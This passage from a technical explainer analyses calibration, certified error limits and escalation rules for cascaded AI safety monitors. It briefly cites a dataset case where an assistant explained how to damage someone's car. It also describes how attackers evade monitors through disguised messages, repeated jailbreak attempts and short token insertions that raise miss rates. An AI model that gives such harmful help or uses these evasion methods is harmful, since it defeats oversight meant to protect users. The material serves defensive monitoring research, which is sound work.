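$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a\cdot\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr).$$

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a curve of any particular shape. It fits a staircase, the function $f$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

without ever decreasing, where $y_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Shen fitted all three methods to the stated confidence of the eleven small models described earlier, using 200 questions from each of the two tests. Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in most cases, sometimes by a large amount. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.687 to 0.030.

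The right correction depends on the questions as well as the model. For Gemma3-4B, the best temperature was 3.24 on ARC, which lowers a stated confidence of 95% to about 71%, and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, which lowers it to about 51%. Across the 14 model-task pairs that temperature scaling could handle, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single shared temperature and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each pair. A correction fitted to ordinary messages could therefore be badly wrong for disguised ones.

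### Why rescaling doesn't find more errors

Suppose a recalibration $g$ is strictly increasing, so that a higher raw score always becomes a higher corrected score. Temperature scaling always has this property, and Platt scaling has it whenever $a$ is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's fits. The proof that $g$ can't improve error detection takes three steps:

1. For any two messages, $c_1 > c_2$ exactly when $g(c_1) > g(c_2)$, so the messages stay in the same order.
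2. A threshold of $g(t)$ on the corrected scores keeps exactly the messages that a threshold of $t$ keeps on the raw scores. Recalibration therefore offers no choice of which messages to escalate that the operator didn't already have.
3. Coverage and risk depend only on which messages the first tier keeps, and AUROC depends only on their order. None of the three can change.

With $T=2$, for example, confidences of 99%, 95% and 90% become 91%, 81% and 75%. The third message is still the first to escalate.

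Measurements are consistent with the proof. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling reduced calibration error but changed no model's AUROC by more than 0.003. The small changes presumably arose because the researchers fitted several separate curves and pooled the results. In *Pinocchio* (2026), a confidence estimator lost both calibration and discrimination on a subject it had not been trained on, and about 100 labelled examples from that subject restored the calibration but not the discrimination.

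One of two exceptions is isotonic regression, which can give different raw scores the same corrected score because the function it fits has flat steps. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average. In the worst cases only one level remained, which left no way to choose a threshold.

The other exception is temperature scaling with three or more labels, where confidence depends on all the alternatives, not just one gap. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives an example where one input has higher confidence than another before scaling (0.576 vs. 0.512) but lower confidence at $T=3$ (0.411 vs. 0.428). *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found that temperature scaling mostly improved the ranking in image classifiers with many labels. But a monitor that chooses between "safe" and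 "unsafe" has only two labels, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) studies why classifiers that can decline to answer do worse than an ideal one that declines exactly the right inputs. It traces the shortfall to ambiguous labels, limited model capacity, poor ranking, small samples and changes in the data. Recalibration that keeps inputs in the same order of confidence hardly affects the part caused by poor ranking. Methods that use more of the model's internal features, or combine several models, can reduce that part because they reorder the inputs. An operator who wants to catch more of the first tier's errors should therefore work on a better signal, such as a probe, before working on rescaling.

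### When temperature scaling can't even fix calibration

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question but is right on only 25% of them. The log-odds of 90% are about 2.20. Dividing them by $T=2$ lowers the confidence to 75%, $T=10$ lowers it to 55%, and $T=100$ lowers it to 50.5%. The log-odds stay positive for any positive $T$, so confidence stays above 50% and exceeds accuracy by more than 25 points.

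Platt scaling with $a=1$ and $b=-3.30$ closes the gap by subtracting 3.30 from the monitor's log-odds. The result is $-1.10$, which corresponds to 25%. The monitor's confidence is then perfectly calibrated but, like Monitor A's in the earlier table, still useless for choosing what to escalate.

In general, if every confidence is above one half and accuracy is below it, temperature scaling leaves

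$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{accuracy}.$$

This limit affected eight of Shen's 22 model-task pairs. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, which puts the floor on its ECE at 0.276, and the best temperature left an ECE of 0.283. Shen describes all eight pairs as within one percentage point of the floor, but by the published accuracies only five are. The other three are 1.5 to 3 points above it, probably because Shen capped $T$ at 100.

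No temperature can make a two-label monitor's confidence match its accuracy on inputs it gets wrong more than half the time, because its confidence in the label it chooses is always at least 50%. A monitor would have to be worse than a coin toss to have this problem overall, but it could easily have it on one kind of input. For example, a first tier might confidently label most disguised attacks as benign.

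### Putting an upper limit on the error rate

A common method is to choose the most permissive threshold whose error rate on the labelled examples is within budget. This is unreliable because the search favours thresholds that happened to perform well on that sample. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method in simulations with 200 labelled examples and a 5% error budget. The chosen threshold's error rate on new data exceeded the budget in 49 to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

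A Clopper-Pearson certificate allows for luck. Suppose the first tier keeps $k$ labelled examples and gets $x$ of them wrong. The certificate's upper limit is the error rate at which seeing $x$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$, usually 5%. Any higher true rate would make so good a result even less likely. When there are no errors, the calculation is short. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of $k$ correct verdicts in a row is $(1-p)^k$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

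$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/k}.$$

If 100 kept examples contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/100}$, or about 3.0%, at 95% confidence. With 5 errors, the limit rises to about 10.2%.

These limits hold for a threshold chosen beforehand. An operator who tries 20 thresholds and picks the best has 20 chances of a lucky result. The usual correction divides $\delta$ by 20, so that each limit has at most a 0.25% chance of being wrong and the chance that any of the 20 is wrong is at most 5%. The limit for 100 examples without an error then rises to about 5.8%.

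Strict error limits need a lot of data. Certifying an error rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 kept examples with no errors, or about 6,000 after correcting for 20 thresholds. For looser limits, a few hundred examples can be enough. In a cascade described in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), about 150 labelled examples allowed a small classifier to keep 62% of inputs under a guarantee, and more than 400 allowed it to keep over 92%.

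If no threshold passes, the safe default is to escalate everything. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) applies this rule to a cascade from a compressed medical model to the full-size version. It also points out that escalating everything provides no evidence about the compressed model's safety, since that model no longer decides anything.

### How few small models passed

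Shen applied this method to the 22 model-task pairs with Platt scaling, 200 labelled questions per test and 95% confidence. With an error budget of 20%, only three pairs had a threshold that passed:

| Model and test | Share of test questions kept | Error rate on kept questions | Error rate on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
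| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

Both models would have met the 20% error budget on ARC without escalating any questions, so their certificates there are due almost entirely to the models' accuracy rather than their confidence. Escalation was needed to meet the budget only on TruthfulQA, where escalating more than half of the questions lowered the error rate by about 7 points.

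No pair passed at 10%, although Qwen2.5-14B made mistakes on only 8.2% of the ARC test questions. The main reason was sample size. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that kept all 200 questions could make at most 8 mistakes, or 4%, and still be certified at 10%. Shen treats refusal as a useful result because it returns the decision to a person, but a refusal can mean that the model is poor or that the sample is too small.

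### Which errors the certificate counts

Harmful messages are so rare that a limit on the overall error rate does little to ensure that a monitor catches them. In the earlier example with 50 harmful messages in 10,000, a first tier that missed all 50 could still meet a 1% limit.

The certificate should instead limit the share of harmful messages that the monitor misses, calculated from harmful examples only. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) did this for general language models prompted to block attacks. Many hosted models return a verdict without a score, so they have no threshold to adjust. The researchers generated 20 candidate prompts, computed a corrected Clopper-Pearson limit for each, and chose the passing prompt that let through the most harmless inputs. A second method used the certificates to guide the search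 for better prompts.

Every certified prompt stayed within its target on held-out test data, but prompts with strict targets flagged many more harmless inputs. With GPT-4o-mini on attacks hidden in documents, the second method's prompt let through 86% of harmless inputs at a target of 30% missed attacks, but only 58% at a target of 10%. A cascade would send the other 42% to the second tier instead of blocking them, which would still leave the second tier with many harmless inputs to check.

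Even a limit on missed attacks applies only to the average over different kinds of attack. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) shows that if the overall limit is $\alpha$ and a dangerous subgroup makes up a share $\pi$ of the cases, the error rate on the subgroup can be as high as $\alpha/\pi$. If one type of jailbreak makes up 2% of the harmful examples, the monitor could miss half of those jailbreaks and still meet a 1% limit.

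### What happens when the inputs change

Guo and colleagues state that recalibration assumes the labelled examples and future inputs come from the same distribution. Certificates need the same assumption. Shen tested what happens when this assumption fails by choosing thresholds on ARC for a 20% error budget and using them on TruthfulQA. The last two columns show the results after temperature scaling was fitted separately to each test.

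| Model | Share kept, raw scores | Error rate, raw scores | Share kept, rescaled | Error rate, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none kept |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

All five models exceeded the budget with raw scores. Four of them kept nearly every question, so the threshold gave almost no protection on the harder test. Rescaling brought Gemma3-12B close to the budget but didn't help Llama3.1-8B, whose confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling also required labelled TruthfulQA questions, which an operator could have used to set a new threshold directly.

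Certified thresholds can also fail when calibration and test data contain different groups of inputs, even without a change of exam. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups with different error rates and score distributions, using Clopper-Pearson thresholds that should exceed their budgets in at most 10% of trials. When the calibration and test data both included all six groups, the thresholds exceeded their budgets in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the thresholds exceeded a 10% budget in 27% of trials and a 20% budget in 30%.

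In experiments with detectors of AI-generated images, the certificate's failures depended on how many of the three hardest image generators were in the test data. With a 20% budget, it never failed with at most one of them, failed in 21% of runs with two, and failed in every run with all three. Using the strictest threshold found for any one calibration group mostly prevented failures in the simulation, but at a 10% budget it reduced the share of inputs kept from 62% to 2%.

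### Attackers don't send average messages

An attacker makes this problem worse by deliberately looking for the hardest group. Suppose a first tier misses 3% of harmful messages, the most its certificate allows. If different wordings got through independently, someone who tried 50 of them would have a 78% chance of finding at least one that works. They could then send it as often as they liked, and the miss rate on those messages would be 100%. The certificate would still be correct for messages like those it was calculated on.

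Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues make the same point about classifiers in general in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), noting that an adversary can "simply repeat any single erroneous example they can find". A limit on average error can't prevent this unless it rules out every error.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can help the defender. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per attack and counted it as successful if any attempt got through. Two prompts from ordinary optimizers had missed 33% and 37% of attacks in the single-attempt test. With repeated attempts, their miss rates rose to about 80%, in one case after only 40 attempts. The strictest certified prompt's miss rate rose from 2% to at most 7%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to 87%. But this prompt also blocked 42% of harmless inputs, and the test varied attacks at random instead of adapting them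 after each failure. The researchers state that their certificate covers neither repeated attempts nor adaptive attackers.

### What a guarantee against changed inputs requires

Some methods extend guarantees to changed inputs by giving more weight to calibration examples that have become more common. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) does this assuming the operator knows how much more likely each input is in the new data than in the old. Large likelihood ratios make the estimate fragile. For example, if a certain disguise appears in 2 of 200 harmful calibration examples but in half of current attacks, those two examples carry half the weight in the estimated miss rate. Reweighting cannot account for a disguise that never appeared in the calibration data.

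Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, tested how much depends on knowing these weights. Their method had to certify both an error limit and a minimum share of inputs decided automatically. Over 1,024 simulated settings, it issued 583 certificates when given the exact weights and only 8 when it had to estimate them, with no violations in either case. They also prove that if the operator knows only an upper bound on the weights, no method can work in every case, however much data it has. When they tried to move from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method issued no certificates.

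Other guarantees limit how far an attacker can alter each input. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, the operator then needs the worst result over all permitted changes to every calibration example, which is a hard problem in itself. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, derives what this would mean for a monitor that checks an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The attacker can alter what the monitor reads, for instance by inserting a limited number of tokens, but not the action itself. If $\delta$ is the risk budget for a session of $H$ actions, and $\bar\eta$ is the largest increase in the miss rate that any permitted change can cause, then

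$$\text{risk under attack} \le \delta + H\bar\eta.$$

The operator can restore the original budget $\delta$ for a session of $H$ actions by calibrating each check to $\delta/H - \bar\eta$, where $\bar\eta$ is the margin, provided this target is above zero. With one action, a 5% budget and a margin of 2 percentage points, the target is 3%. With 20 actions, each check's share of the budget is only 0.25%, so the margin would have to be below 0.25 percentage points.

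Measured margins are much larger. In Ray's tests, one fixed 16-token insertion raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 monitors. Ray tested only one threshold, and a much stricter one might be less exposed, but it is very unlikely that a margin below 5 points could be verified for those monitors. Ray concludes that calibration on ordinary violations is "not a security boundary". A jailbreak can also rewrite the whole message, and a limit on inserted tokens doesn't cover that.

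Goldwasser and colleagues drop the limit on changes and let the attacker choose any test inputs. Their guarantee requires a large batch of unlabelled inputs from the period under attack and a classifier that can decline to decide. In a cascade, declining means escalating. The algorithm looks for alternative classifiers that agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on many of the new inputs, and it declines the inputs where they disagree. It can therefore decline a sudden cluster of near-identical messages even if each one looks normal.

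This guarantee is hard to apply to a live monitor, which must decide on each message as it arrives, though an operator could run the check daily on past traffic. The main theorem also assumes that some classifier of the chosen type makes no errors. If the best one has an error rate of $\eta$, errors and unnecessary rejections can't be guaranteed to fall below roughly $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is about 10% when $\eta$ is 1%. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) improves the guarantee when declining to predict carries a fixed penalty, but the upper bound on the loss still grows with the number of inputs the attacker has changed.

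Another approach updates the guarantee as inputs arrive. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested such a method on 16 streams of questions that an adversary had arranged in the worst order for the system. The new method never exceeded its error budget, while two standard certification methods each exceeded theirs on 4 streams. However, the new method avoided errors on 9 streams by never answering. The adversary could reorder existing questions but not write new ones.

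An operator can also try to detect when the assumption behind a certificate has failed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations produced by recent attack prompts with those from each known attack method. Its detector raises an alarm only if no known method explains the last ten prompts, three times in a row, and the system then escalates everything that follows. The detector caught 46% of new attack methods, and a version that uses the whole history caught 65%. Adding either version to an existing guardrail raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were escalated by 7 to 10 percentage points. However, the detector needs a stream of attack prompts and takes 12 of them to clear the old method from its memory, so an attacker who needs only one success may succeed before it reacts.

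## Rules for deciding which inputs to escalate

A certified threshold limits how often the first tier is wrong on the inputs it keeps. The operator can't tell from the threshold whether the second tier would do better on the inputs it receives. If both models misjudge an input, escalating it costs money without correcting the error. The best escalation rule therefore depends on both models, although most cascades use only the first tier's score.

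### Four rules

Let $s$ be the first tier's harm score for a message $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Escalate when | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | $\max(s,\,1-s) < t$ | The score |
| Band between two thresholds | $\tau_{\text{low}} \le s \le \tau_{\text{high}}$ | The score |
| Nearest the median | $\lvert F(s) - 0.5\rvert \le k/2$ | The scores of other recent messages |
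| Learned benefit | $d(x) > \lambda$ | Labelled examples that both tiers have judged |

Here $F(s)$ is the share of messages that score below $s$, $k$ is the share to escalate, and $d(x)$ is another model's prediction of how much the second tier would improve the verdict.

With only two possible verdicts, a confidence threshold $t$ is equivalent to a band centered on 0.5. For example, setting $t$ to 0.7 escalates scores between 0.3 and 0.7. A band with $\tau_{\text{high}}$ set to 1 is the same as the suspicion rule.

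The median rule has the advantage of fixing the escalation rate exactly. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, escalating the middle scores gave more consistent results than escalating the highest or lowest, but they wouldn't recommend the rule for a deployed system. If 50 of 10,000 messages are harmful and the probe ranks all 50 at the top, a rule that escalates the middle 10% selects the messages ranked from about 4,500 to 5,500 and misses every harmful one.

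A rule can also use more than one score per message. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026) monitors diffusion language models, which write a reply by refining a whole draft over many steps. A low-compute probe scores the draft at every step, and the system escalates if more than a set number of those scores are uncertain.

### Setting two thresholds from costs

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, prove that a band is the best rule when the cheap score is calibrated and the expensive check is always right. They studied checks on a model's reasoning, but their cost formula also works for a monitor. Let $h$ be the calibrated probability that a message is harmful. If a second-tier check costs 1, a missed harmful message costs $M$ and a wrongly blocked harmless one costs $B$, the cheapest choice has an expected cost of

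$$\min\{\,1,\; M h,\; B(1-h)\,\}.$$

The three terms are the costs of escalating, releasing and blocking. Escalating is cheapest when

$$\frac{1}{M} < h < 1 - \frac{1}{B}.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$ and $B = 20$, the band runs from 0.001 to 0.95. Releasing a message with a 4% chance of being harmful would cost 40 on average, and blocking it would cost 19.2, so a check that costs 1 is well worth it. If the operator never lets the first tier block a message alone, $B$ is effectively infinite and the upper threshold rises to 1.

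By the same formula, an operator who escalates only messages that score above 0.10 is treating a missed harmful message as no worse than the cost of ten checks. Few operators would accept that if the message asked for help with a biological weapon. The threshold may still be reasonable if the scores aren't calibrated, or if the second tier can't handle more messages.

An attacker can undermine the calculation by disguising a harmful message so that it gets a low score. If the score is 0.0005, the formula puts the expected loss from releasing the message at 0.5 and recommends release. Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs no calibration and adjusts its thresholds as results arrive. It sends a small random share of the confident cases to the stronger check, because confident mistakes would otherwise go undetected.

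### When a cascade can beat its stronger model

Suppose the second tier's verdict replaces the first tier's whenever the system escalates. The cascade is then wrong in two situations: it stops early and the weak model is wrong, or it escalates and the strong model is wrong. Therefore

$$P(\text{cascade wrong}) = P(\text{stop})\,P(\text{weak wrong}\mid\text{stop}) + P(\text{escalate})\,P(\text{strong wrong}\mid\text{escalate}).$$

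If the strong model checked everything, its error rate would be

$$P(\text{strong wrong}) = P(\text{stop})\,P(\text{strong wrong}\mid\text{stop}) + P(\text{escalate})\,P(\text{strong wrong}\mid\text{escalate}).$$

The last terms are identical, so subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$P(\text{cascade wrong}) - P(\text{strong wrong}) = P(\text{stop})\,\bigl[P(\text{weak wrong}\mid\text{stop}) - P(\text{strong wrong}\mid\text{stop})\bigr].$$

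The difference in errors between the cascade and the strong model alone depends only on the inputs the first tier keeps. The cascade is worse if the strong model would have made fewer errors on those inputs. For example, suppose the first tier keeps 9,000 of 10,000 messages and gets 90 of them wrong. The cascade makes 30 more errors than the strong model alone if the strong model would have got 60 of the 9,000 wrong, and 30 fewer if it would have got 120 wrong.

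A cascade is more accurate than its strong model only if, among the inputs it doesn't escalate, those that only the weak model gets right outnumber those that only the strong model gets right. In *JevCascade* (2026), cascades of small classifiers matched the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model on seven sources of test questions, using 1.0 to 6.3 units of computing instead of 11, and exceeded it on six. But on some sources, escalating the inputs with the lowest confidence was no better than escalating at random.

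Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much smaller gains. They put a cheap classifier called Jev in front of several language models that grade text against a list of criteria. Jev's confidence predicted its errors reasonably well on most of the nine test sets. However, when Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, no cascade from Jev to one of the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points.

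A cascade can also be more accurate than its second model simply because its first model is better. On a set of learner essays, a cascade that started with another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, was 17.4 points more accurate than the language model it escalated to. But Decider alone scored 47% and the language model 30%, so escalation added almost no accuracy compared with keeping all of Decider's verdicts.

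Escalating to a weaker model can sometimes improve accuracy. The cascades in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) started with their most accurate model. For three kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements by a model), accuracy peaked when the cascades escalated 20 to 30% of inputs to the next model. For another kind, any amount of escalation reduced accuracy.

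For harmful messages, the identity is less favourable. Under the suspicion rule, the first tier keeps a message only by releasing it, so it is wrong about every harmful message it keeps. The recall lost by using a cascade instead of the strong model alone is therefore

$$P(\text{stop}\mid\text{harmful}) \times P(\text{strong right}\mid\text{stop, harmful}),$$

which can't be negative. In the earlier example, the first tier kept 5 of 50 harmful messages. If the strong model would have caught 4 of those, it would have had a recall of 80% alone, against the cascade's 72%. When attackers raised the number kept to 35, the loss would have grown from 8 points to 56, assuming the strong model could still catch 80% of them. This kind of cascade can beat its second tier by raising fewer false alarms, but it can never catch more harmful messages. A cascade whose first tier can also block messages could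 do so.

### The best rule compares both models

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for a two-model cascade. Let $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ be the true chances that the weak and strong models are right about input $x$, and let $c$ be the cost of a check, with an error costing 1. Keeping the input has an expected cost of $1-\eta_1(x)$, and escalating it costs $1-\eta_2(x)+c$. Escalation is therefore worthwhile exactly when

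$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c.$$

The following made-up messages show how this differs from escalating the least confident verdicts.

| Message | Chance weak model is right | Chance strong model is right | Benefit of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline chemistry question | 55% | 57% | +2 points |
| Request in a language the strong model handles badly | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Harmful request in technical jargon | 70% | 98% | +28 points |

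If only one check is allowed, a rule based on the weak model's confidence escalates the chemistry question, where the strong model is hardly better than the weak one. If two are allowed, it also escalates the foreign-language request, which makes the verdict on that request worse. The best rule escalates only the request in technical jargon.

If the strong model has the same error rate on every input (for example, if it is always right), the benefit of escalating depends only on $\eta_1(x)$, the weak model's chance of being right on input $x$, so the best rule is to escalate the inputs with the lowest $\eta_1(x)$. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that $\eta_1$ is enough to decide which inputs to escalate when it ranks them in the same order as $\eta_1-\eta_2$, where $\eta_2(x)$ is the strong model's chance of being right. Their proof uses the true value of $\eta_1$, so a weak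 model whose reported confidence tracks its errors poorly can still do badly when this condition holds.

They identify three situations in which confidence can fail, and tested each on image classifiers:

- **The strong model is a specialist.** They paired a general classifier with a larger model trained on all the dog images in a standard collection but only a few of the others. A confidence rule sent the larger model many non-dog images, on which it did badly.
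- **Some labels are random.** Neither model can reliably predict the labels, so the weak model has low confidence and escalation is wasted. Borderline policy cases are a close parallel in monitoring.
- **Test inputs differ from training inputs.** They trained both models on data in which some classes were rare, then tested them on data in which all classes were equally common. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the smaller one's confidence didn't reflect this.

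Running the strong model to find out whether it would help defeats the purpose of a cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the benefit of escalating from the weak model's output probabilities. Using this network to decide when to escalate gave higher accuracy than using confidence in all three situations, but hardly at all higher when both models were good general classifiers. In one test with a less specialized dog model, a version of the network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units overfit its training examples.

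*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) argues that predicting what a much larger model will get wrong may itself require a large model. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) had some success with a tiny model that read only the question and estimated how confident the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would be. They combined this estimate with signals from inside the 13-billion-parameter version to predict when that version would be wrong and the larger one right. This reduced escalations by up to 42.5%. However, the larger version was only about five times the size of the smaller one, and the gap between a probe and a large monitor is far wider.

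### Errors that both models share

A small model's confidence can be especially unhelpful on questions that are hard for both models. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), small and large models from three families answered difficult reasoning questions in many languages. The large models corrected 15 to 18% of the small models' answers, but these corrections weren't concentrated among the low-confidence answers. Even in the most confident fifth of answers, the small models were wrong 63 to 86% of the time, and the large models corrected only 16 to 22% of those errors.

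Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, gives a formula for how shared difficulty reduces the value of a confidence score. It compares escalating the least confident inputs with escalating the same number at random, and averages the gain in accuracy over all escalation rates. For two models, the gain is

$$\text{average gain} = \Gamma_{\text{weak}} - \Gamma_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \Gamma_m = a_m(1-a_m)\bigl(\text{AUROC}_m - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr),$$

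where $a_m$ is model $m$'s accuracy. Both AUROCs use the weak model's confidence. $\text{AUROC}_{\text{weak}}$ measures how well it separates the weak model's right answers from its wrong ones, and $\text{AUROC}_{\text{strong}}$ measures how well it separates the strong model's.

Suppose the weak model is 80% accurate, the strong model is 90% accurate, and $\text{AUROC}_{\text{weak}}$ is 0.8. If the weak model's confidence contains no information about the strong model's errors, the average gain is $0.16 \times 0.3 = 0.048$, or 4.8 percentage points. If the confidence predicts both models' errors equally well, the gain falls by $0.09 \times 0.3 = 0.027$, to 2.1 points. The confidence identifies the weak model's errors just as well in both cases, but in the second case, more of the escalated inputs are ones the strong model also gets wrong.

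Bouchard also tested this with simulated scores that each had an AUROC of 0.90 for the weak model's own errors. As the scores depended more on difficulty shared with other models, the gain over random escalation fell on all five benchmarks. On maths problems it fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, so escalating by a score that identified the weak model's errors well was worse than escalating at random.

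Bouchard's main experiment used eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, trivia, short factual questions, maths and programming. It compared nine scores. Five were calculated directly from token probabilities, two came from models trained to predict whether the current answer was right, and two came from models trained to predict the benefit of escalating. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half the questions to choose the models and thresholds and the other half to test them, and repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits.

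On average, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same money, depending on the benchmark and the score. Many of the budgets were too small for the strongest model, so these gains don't mean the cascades beat it. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model gave no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

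For scores based on the text of the question and answer, training on the benefit of escalating raised the gain from 4.7 to 7.3 points on programming and from 5.3 to 7.2 on trivia, but made no difference on general knowledge. On general knowledge and short factual questions, the best of the nine scores was a simple average calculated from token probabilities. An operator should therefore test this average before building a learned score.

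The more accurate of two weak models isn't always the better first stage. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B worked better as a first stage than a model that was more accurate alone, because it assessed its own answers more reliably.

### Predicting the benefit in a safety monitor

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, apply the idea of predicted benefit to safety monitoring. Their first tier is a probe that estimates whether a conversation is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to significant harm. Their second tier, which they call the expert, is a larger language model. A second probe uses the same activations to estimate how much the expert would improve the score. They call this benefit the delegation value:

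$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y\mid x),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. If a conversation is high-stakes and the probe gives that label a probability of 0.2 while the expert gives it 0.9, the delegation value is +0.7. If the conversation is low-stakes and the scores are the same, the value is −0.7, because the expert would make the verdict worse.

An operator can't calculate $v$ for a new message, since the correct label is unknown. The method therefore works in three steps:

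1. Run the probe and the expert on labelled examples, and calculate $v$ for each.
2. Train the second probe to predict $v$ from the activations. Its output is $d(x)$, and the system escalates when $d(x) > \lambda$.
3. Choose $\lambda$ on separate examples. The procedure discards thresholds that cost more than another without performing better, then tests the rest from strictest to most permissive until one fails to meet the budget with enough statistical confidence. Among those that pass, it picks the best performer.

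The result is a guarantee on the escalation rate:

$$P(\text{escalation rate} \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the budget and the tests used $\delta = 10\%$. Unlike the median rule, this allows the system to decide on each message as it arrives. It can also leave part of the budget unspent when more checks wouldn't help. The guarantee limits cost, not missed harm, and a system that never escalates would satisfy it.

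Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets: conversations about online harm, clinical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and chats in which a model uses software tools. The probes ran on Llama-3.2-1B, and the expert was Gemma-3-27B. The comparison method escalated the inputs whose probe scores were nearest the median in batches of 128. At a 35% budget, predicting the delegation value raised AUROC for separating high-stakes from low-stakes conversations by 0.040 and accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. When both methods chose from the same batches, the gains were 0.038 and 2.8 percentage points, so nearly all of the improvement came from predicting the delegation value.

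Part of the improvement came from escalating conversations where the expert was most useful. At a 20% budget, the median rule escalated 35% of the tool-use chats and 11% of the conversations about online harm, while the new method escalated 8% and 32%, respectively. The expert's average advantage over the probe was more than twice as large on the conversations about online harm as on the tool-use chats.

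They also tried a weak expert, Llama-3.2-1B, which was less accurate than the probe. With this expert, the gains at a 35% budget were 4.4 points in AUROC and 6.6 points in accuracy. At an 80% budget, the method escalated only about 35% of inputs, while the median rule escalated the full 80%. Over 500 random splits of the data with a 30% budget, the escalation rate exceeded the budget in 3.0% of splits with the strong expert and 4.0% with the weak one, below the permitted 10%.

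The method can also guarantee accuracy instead of cost. It missed an 80% accuracy target in 5.6% of splits, compared with 43.6% for simply choosing a threshold that had met the target on the labelled examples. But it escalated 45% of inputs instead of 21%, and in about a third of splits it couldn't certify any threshold.

#### A harmful check and a missed one

Two examples from the paper, both at a 20% budget, show how uncertainty can choose the wrong messages.

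In one case, a medical practitioner submitted a report on a wrist scan. The probe gave it a score of 0.051, correctly classifying it as low-stakes. The uncertainty rule ranked it 24th of 128 and escalated it because the score, though low enough to look confident, was close to the batch median. The expert wrongly scored it near 1.00. Averaging the two scores would still give about 0.53, just enough to change the verdict. The second probe predicted a delegation value of −0.66, so the new method kept the correct verdict.

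In the other conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the assistant explained how. The conversation was labeled high-stakes, but the probe scored it near 0. The uncertainty rule ranked it 100th of 128 and didn't escalate it. The second probe predicted that the expert would help, and the expert scored the conversation near 1.00.

The car conversation, a confident miss, shows that activations can contain evidence of a mistake even when the probe's score is confident. But the paper doesn't report what share of confident misses the method catches, and the request about the car was not disguised. With the strong expert, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of delegation values was only 0.33.

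The test sets were also half high-stakes, so a 35% budget there isn't comparable to a 35% budget in ordinary traffic. The delegation value gives equal weight to corrected false alarms and corrected misses. An operator who mainly wants to prevent misses could give high-stakes examples more weight when training the second probe, though Pona and colleagues didn't test this.

### Whether attackers can manipulate a learned rule

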